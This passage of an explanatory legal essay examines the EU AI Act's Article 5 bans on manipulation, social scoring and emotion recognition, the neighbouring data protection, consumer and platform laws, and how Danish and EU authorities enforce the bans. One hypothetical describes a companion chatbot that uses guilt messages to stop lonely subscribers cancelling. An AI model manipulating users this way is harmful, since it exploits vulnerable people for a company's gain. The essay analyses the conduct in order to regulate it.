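The ban on social scoring fits less well. The profile evaluates someone over time and uses data from an unrelated context, but receiving an offer is not obviously worse treatment. The European Commission says the ban does not cover lawful advertising based on relevant data, but that such advertising could fall within it if, for example, it involves unfair differential pricing. The betting company would therefore run a greater risk of breaching the ban if it gave tired customers worse odds.

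The ban on emotion recognition does not apply, even though inferring moods is central to the scheme. Lawmakers limited the ban to workplaces and education because of the imbalance of power there, and the European Commission says that it does not cover emotion recognition used to advertise to customers. But lawmakers also adopted the ban because the technology is unreliable, and García Majado observes that unreliable systems can do harm outside those settings too.

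If the wearer's employer had supplied the wristband, inferring the wearer's mood would be illegal, except for medical or safety reasons. Inferring fatigue would not be, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. This makes sense for the recital's example of systems that detect tired pilots and drivers to prevent accidents, but fatigue may be just as useful to an advertiser as sadness.

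### Do other laws fill the gap?

A system that Article 5 does not cover may still be illegal. The European Commission says the bans add to existing law, and three other sets of rules are relevant to the wristband.

**Data protection.** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone using personal data to have a legal basis and to treat the people concerned fairly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, European data protection authorities regard dark patterns and nudging as breaches of fairness. The Guidelines cite a 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a large social network needed consent to personalise advertising with data about users' activity outside the network. The betting company would probably need consent too.

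Neuwirth and Migliorini's objection that people give up their privacy for convenience applies here too. But the law requires consent to be free and informed, and few people would knowingly agree to receive betting offers when they are least able to refuse. More people might agree to a vague request buried in the wristband's settings, but that consent would be easier to challenge.

**Consumer law** is a better fit. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans certain practices that distort consumers' economic behaviour, without requiring significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a practice need only be likely to influence the average consumer's decision. The directive also protects people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or "credulity", although a tired person is not necessarily credulous. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the manipulation bans in the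 proposed AI Act added little to this law, which seems right for hidden commercial timing.

But consumer law applies only to dealings between businesses and consumers, so the directive would not apply if a political campaign used the wristband to time its messages. Separate EU rules on online political advertising require explicit consent for targeting with personal data and forbid profiling based on sensitive categories of data.

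**Platform law** covers less of the example. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. This rule would matter if the offers appeared on a social network with such an interface, but a wristband maker is not usually a platform. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the rule applies only where the GDPR does not.

Together these laws cover much of what Article 5 misses, at least when someone is selling something. They also reproduce Neuwirth and Migliorini's problem on a larger scale. A data protection authority might look at the wristband's data and a consumer authority might look at the betting offers, without either seeing how the whole scheme worked.

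## Can the bans be enforced?

Neuwirth and Migliorini worry that harm is difficult to trace to hidden influence. This problem arises mainly under the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities, because only these two of the original four require harm. To stop unlawful social scoring, an authority has to show that a score led to unfavourable treatment, which usually leaves a record. To stop police from illegally scanning faces in a street, it has to show that they did it and that no exception applied. Manipulation is the hardest of the four to prove, and the legislature rewrote most of what an authority has to show to prove it.

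### What an authority has to prove

| Element | 2021 proposal | Final Act | Proof is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The system used the technique "in order to" distort behaviour | Distorting behaviour is the objective or the effect | Easier |
| Judgement | No separate condition | The technique appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision | Harder |
| Decision | No separate condition | The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Harder |
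| Type of harm | Physical or psychological | Financial harm counts too | Easier |
| Seriousness | Any such harm | Significant harm | Harder |

Both versions cover harm that is only likely, so an authority does not have to wait for an injury.

The change that most helps authorities is that an effect on behaviour is now enough for a ban to apply, without proof of intent. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had objected to the earlier wording because few sellers would admit that they intended to manipulate people. Companies already disguise what digital products are for, for example by marketing spyware as a way to keep track of children. Under the final wording, an authority can examine what a product does to its users, whatever the seller says it is for.

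The word "purposefully" before "manipulative or deceptive techniques" could have brought the problem back. Denmark's digital agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), which supervises this ban there, explains in its *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker* (2025) that nobody at the company needs to have chosen such a technique, because a system can develop one over time. This strains the ordinary meaning of "purposefully", but otherwise a company could escape the ban by letting its software learn to manipulate through trial and error.

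The new conditions on judgement and decisions make enforcement harder because the authority has to compare what a person did with what they would have done without the system, which nobody can observe.

Authorities disagree on how strong this proof must be. Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen requires proof that the person would more likely than not have decided differently without the system. The Commission requires only a plausible or reasonably likely causal link, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). They also disagree on which effects count. The Danish agency refers to behaviour that a system has already distorted, while the Commission, according to the law firm Freshfields, includes effects that are likely or that the system is capable of causing.

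The Commission's reading suits the ban better. If authorities had to wait until users had changed their behaviour, they could rarely act before harm occurred, unless they could prove that distortion was the objective. The stricter Danish standard makes more sense for a large fine than for an order to change a product.

### How much harm is significant?

Denemark criticises the Act for leaving "significant harm" undefined. Recital 29 suggests a broad meaning that includes financial loss, but the EU's Court of Justice has not confirmed this reading. Denemark adds that the Act's rules on high-risk systems refer to harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A company could use this difference to argue that financial loss alone is not "significant harm", although the recital is a good counterargument.

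Digitaliseringsstyrelsen lists factors for judging whether harm is significant instead of defining the term. They include how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be undone, how many people it affects and whether they are vulnerable. One example is a person paying out a large share of their wealth and being unable to recover it alone. Another is many people each losing an inconvenient sum.

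The agency applies these factors to a fictional chatbot that poses as a teenager and texts parents about an unpaid train fine. One parent's small payment is not significant harm, but when more than 100 parents pay, the number of victims and their combined loss make the harm significant. An investigator who looked at complaints one at a time could therefore clear a system that breaks the law.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also object that harm can build up without any single event being serious enough to trigger the ban. They compare manipulation to abuse between partners, where the law increasingly considers a pattern of control as well as separate assaults. Adding up losses across people partly answers this objection. As an alternative to a harm test, they point to Canadian privacy law, which allows organisations to use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would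 consider appropriate in the circumstances. Authorities would not have to prove harm under such a rule, but it would reduce legal certainty somewhat.

### Does the law need a new idea of harm?

Neuwirth and Migliorini consider the limits of tort law a deeper problem than a missing definition. Tort law lets victims of wrongful harm sue, but it offers a remedy only for harms that it recognises as "actionable". It developed in response to the risks of industrial machinery, and in many countries, they argue, it still recognises little beyond bodily injury and its psychological consequences.

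According to Neuwirth and Migliorini, the practices in Article 5 injure people in other ways, by interfering with thought, assigning people identities without asking them, and taking away the unobserved time in which they can step out of their public roles. The practices also harm society, because people who feel watched express themselves less freely. Neuwirth and Migliorini compare this to environmental law, which has begun to protect the collective interest in a healthy environment. They conclude that the law must treat all these harms as actionable.

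Their point about dignity is sound, though European law has already moved in this direction. They note that human rights have led courts to recognise harm to privacy, and the GDPR allows compensation for non-material damage. Harm to society is harder to fit into tort law because a court awarding damages must decide whom to pay and how much.

A regulator would gain little from a wider idea of harm. Most of the bans in Article 5 require no proof of harm. The manipulation ban does have a significant harm condition, and a regulator could argue that losing one's autonomy meets it, as Denemark suggests it may. But a court would probably want something more, because the regulator already has to prove that the technique appreciably impaired someone's ability to decide. If the same impairment also counted as the harm, the harm condition would be pointless.

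An argument about dignity would help people seeking damages more. The Act lets them complain to an authority, but to get compensation they have to bring a claim under other laws, where it matters which harms they can sue over. They would still have to prove that the system caused their harm, and the argument does not help with that.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) discusses two cases that illustrate the difficulty of attributing harm. A Belgian man died by suicide after talking with a chatbot for six weeks, and his widow blames those conversations. Krook thinks it would be difficult to attribute the death to the chatbot alone, because the man was already in despair. In Britain, a coroner found that online content contributed to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. Instagram and Pinterest had recommended more than 20,000 images and videos to her about depression and self-harm.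 Krook treats this as a precedent for harm that accumulates, but a coroner establishes how someone died and does not decide who has to pay damages.

### A companion chatbot that uses guilt

A hypothetical case shows which elements are hard to prove. An app sells a chatbot as a friend for €20 a month, and a lonely subscriber talks to it every evening. When the subscriber starts to cancel, the chatbot replies that it will be alone and asks what it did wrong. The subscriber stays, and the same thing happens several times over the next year, during which the subscriber pays €240.

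Krook points out that chatbot users are aware of the conversation, which makes a subliminal technique hard to prove. Earlier topics could still influence later choices without users noticing, which is known as priming, but Krook expects any such claim to be very hard to prove in court. The guilt messages fit much better among manipulative techniques, which the ban covers even when people notice them. Loneliness is not on the list of protected vulnerabilities, so an authority would probably have to rely on the manipulation ban.

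The company may reply that it clearly labels the chatbot as AI. Krook considers such labels weak protection, because people can know that a companion is artificial and still become attached to it, just as an audience can fall for a magic trick. Some users of Replika, a chatbot sold as an AI friend, consider it a friend even though they know it isn't human. So the label would prove little about whether the guilt worked.

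**Objective or effect.** Krook suggests inferring a designer's intention from a product's stated purpose, and quotes Replika's promise of an "actual emotional connection". That would show that the company wanted users to become attached, but not that it wanted to distort their decisions. The effect of the messages is easier to prove.

**Distorted behaviour and a different decision.** The subscriber had already started to cancel, which is unusually good evidence of what they would otherwise have done. Under a Danish rule of thumb, behaviour is probably not materially distorted if the person would most likely have acted the same way anyway. The company could still argue that the subscriber had second thoughts, or enjoyed the conversations enough to stay.

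**Impaired judgement** is probably the easiest element to dispute. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen would consider how intensively the chatbot interacted with the subscriber, what else influenced the decision, and how closely the technique was linked to any loss of judgement. Daily conversations over a year are intensive, and the agency lists exploiting emotional vulnerability as an example of impairment. But the subscriber had weeks between payments to think it over. In the train fine case, the agency considers parents able to think critically about the false story until the chatbot adds time pressure and a stream of emotional messages. A hidden cancel button would strengthen the subscriber's case. According to Privacy World, the Commission counts dark patterns as manipulative or deceptive when they are likely to cause significant harm.

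For most people, €240 over a year would not be significant harm. But if the guilt messages led 10,000 subscribers to pay that much each, the total would be €2.4 million, and the harm would probably be significant under the Danish approach. Psychological harm to one person could be enough, for example if the subscriber withdrew from friends and needed long psychiatric treatment. As Krook notes, the Act covers harm that accumulates over time. But the subscriber was lonely before installing the app, so the authority would have to separate the chatbot's contribution from other causes.

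The authority would therefore have a reasonable case about how the company treats its subscribers as a whole, but a weak one about this subscriber alone.

### What evidence would help?

The best evidence would probably come from the company. Its conversation logs could show whether the guilt messages appear mainly when people try to leave. The chatbot's instructions and training targets could show whether the company rewarded the chatbot for keeping subscribers. If the company had tested different messages on different users, the results would come close to showing what people would have done without the guilt messages.

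Suppose 20 of every 100 people who start to cancel a subscription stay after a neutral message, and 30 of every 100 stay after a guilt message. If the company assigned the messages at random to enough people, this is good evidence that the guilt message kept about 10 more subscribers in every 100. But nobody can tell which 10 of the 30 they are. If the guilt message drove nobody away, the chance that any one of the 30 stayed because of it is about one in three.

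On these figures alone, a subscriber who had to prove that causation was more likely than not would lose in court, and a regulator applying the Danish standard to that subscriber would also fail. However, Article 5 also covers distorting the behaviour of "a group of persons", and the experiment shows that kind of distortion. Neuwirth and Migliorini's worry about tracing harm is therefore more serious for claimants than for regulators.

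If the company had run no such test, an authority could recruit volunteers and give some a version without the guilt messages. This would work less well, because a short study cannot reproduce a year of attachment, and researchers could not ethically expose lonely people to serious harm. The company may also have kept no logs. Krook notes that the Act has not so far classified chatbots as high-risk, so its record-keeping rules for high-risk systems would not guarantee that logs exist.

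### Who enforces the bans?

Enforcement falls mainly to national market surveillance authorities, a type of body that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe as common in EU product law. A country can divide the work among several. Denmark's arrangements, as set out in Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* (2025), are as follows:

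- The digital agency supervises the bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities, social scoring, scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition at work or in education.
- The data protection authority supervises the bans on crime prediction and on sorting people by biometric data.
- The court administration supervises the courts' use of AI outside their judicial work, and the courts themselves deal with its use in judging cases.

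Denmark has opted out of EU cooperation in justice matters, so the ban on live biometric identification by police does not apply there, and better definitions would not change that.

The Commission's Guidelines should make enforcement more uniform. Pingen's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes consistent application as one of their aims. But the Guidelines are not binding, so authorities and national courts can depart from them, as the Danish agency seems to have done on causation, until the Court of Justice settles the question.

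Pingen reports that authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 5. For large companies the limit is the higher of the two, which is the percentage once turnover exceeds €500 million. The penalty rules, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, require penalties to be proportionate and dissuasive, and to take account of small companies' economic viability. A start-up selling a companion chatbot would probably pay far less than the maximum.

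Authorities could not impose fines under the Act until 2 August 2025, six months after the bans began to apply. The right to complain to an authority followed on 2 August 2026, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen. The agency also says the bans cover AI systems, such as ChatGPT, and not the models inside them, such as GPT-5. The Commission supervises general-purpose models under a different part of the Act, so its actions under those rules are not Article 5 cases.

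About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had yet announced any action to enforce them and that the power to do so was highly scattered. In September 2026 the Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections concerning prohibited practices.
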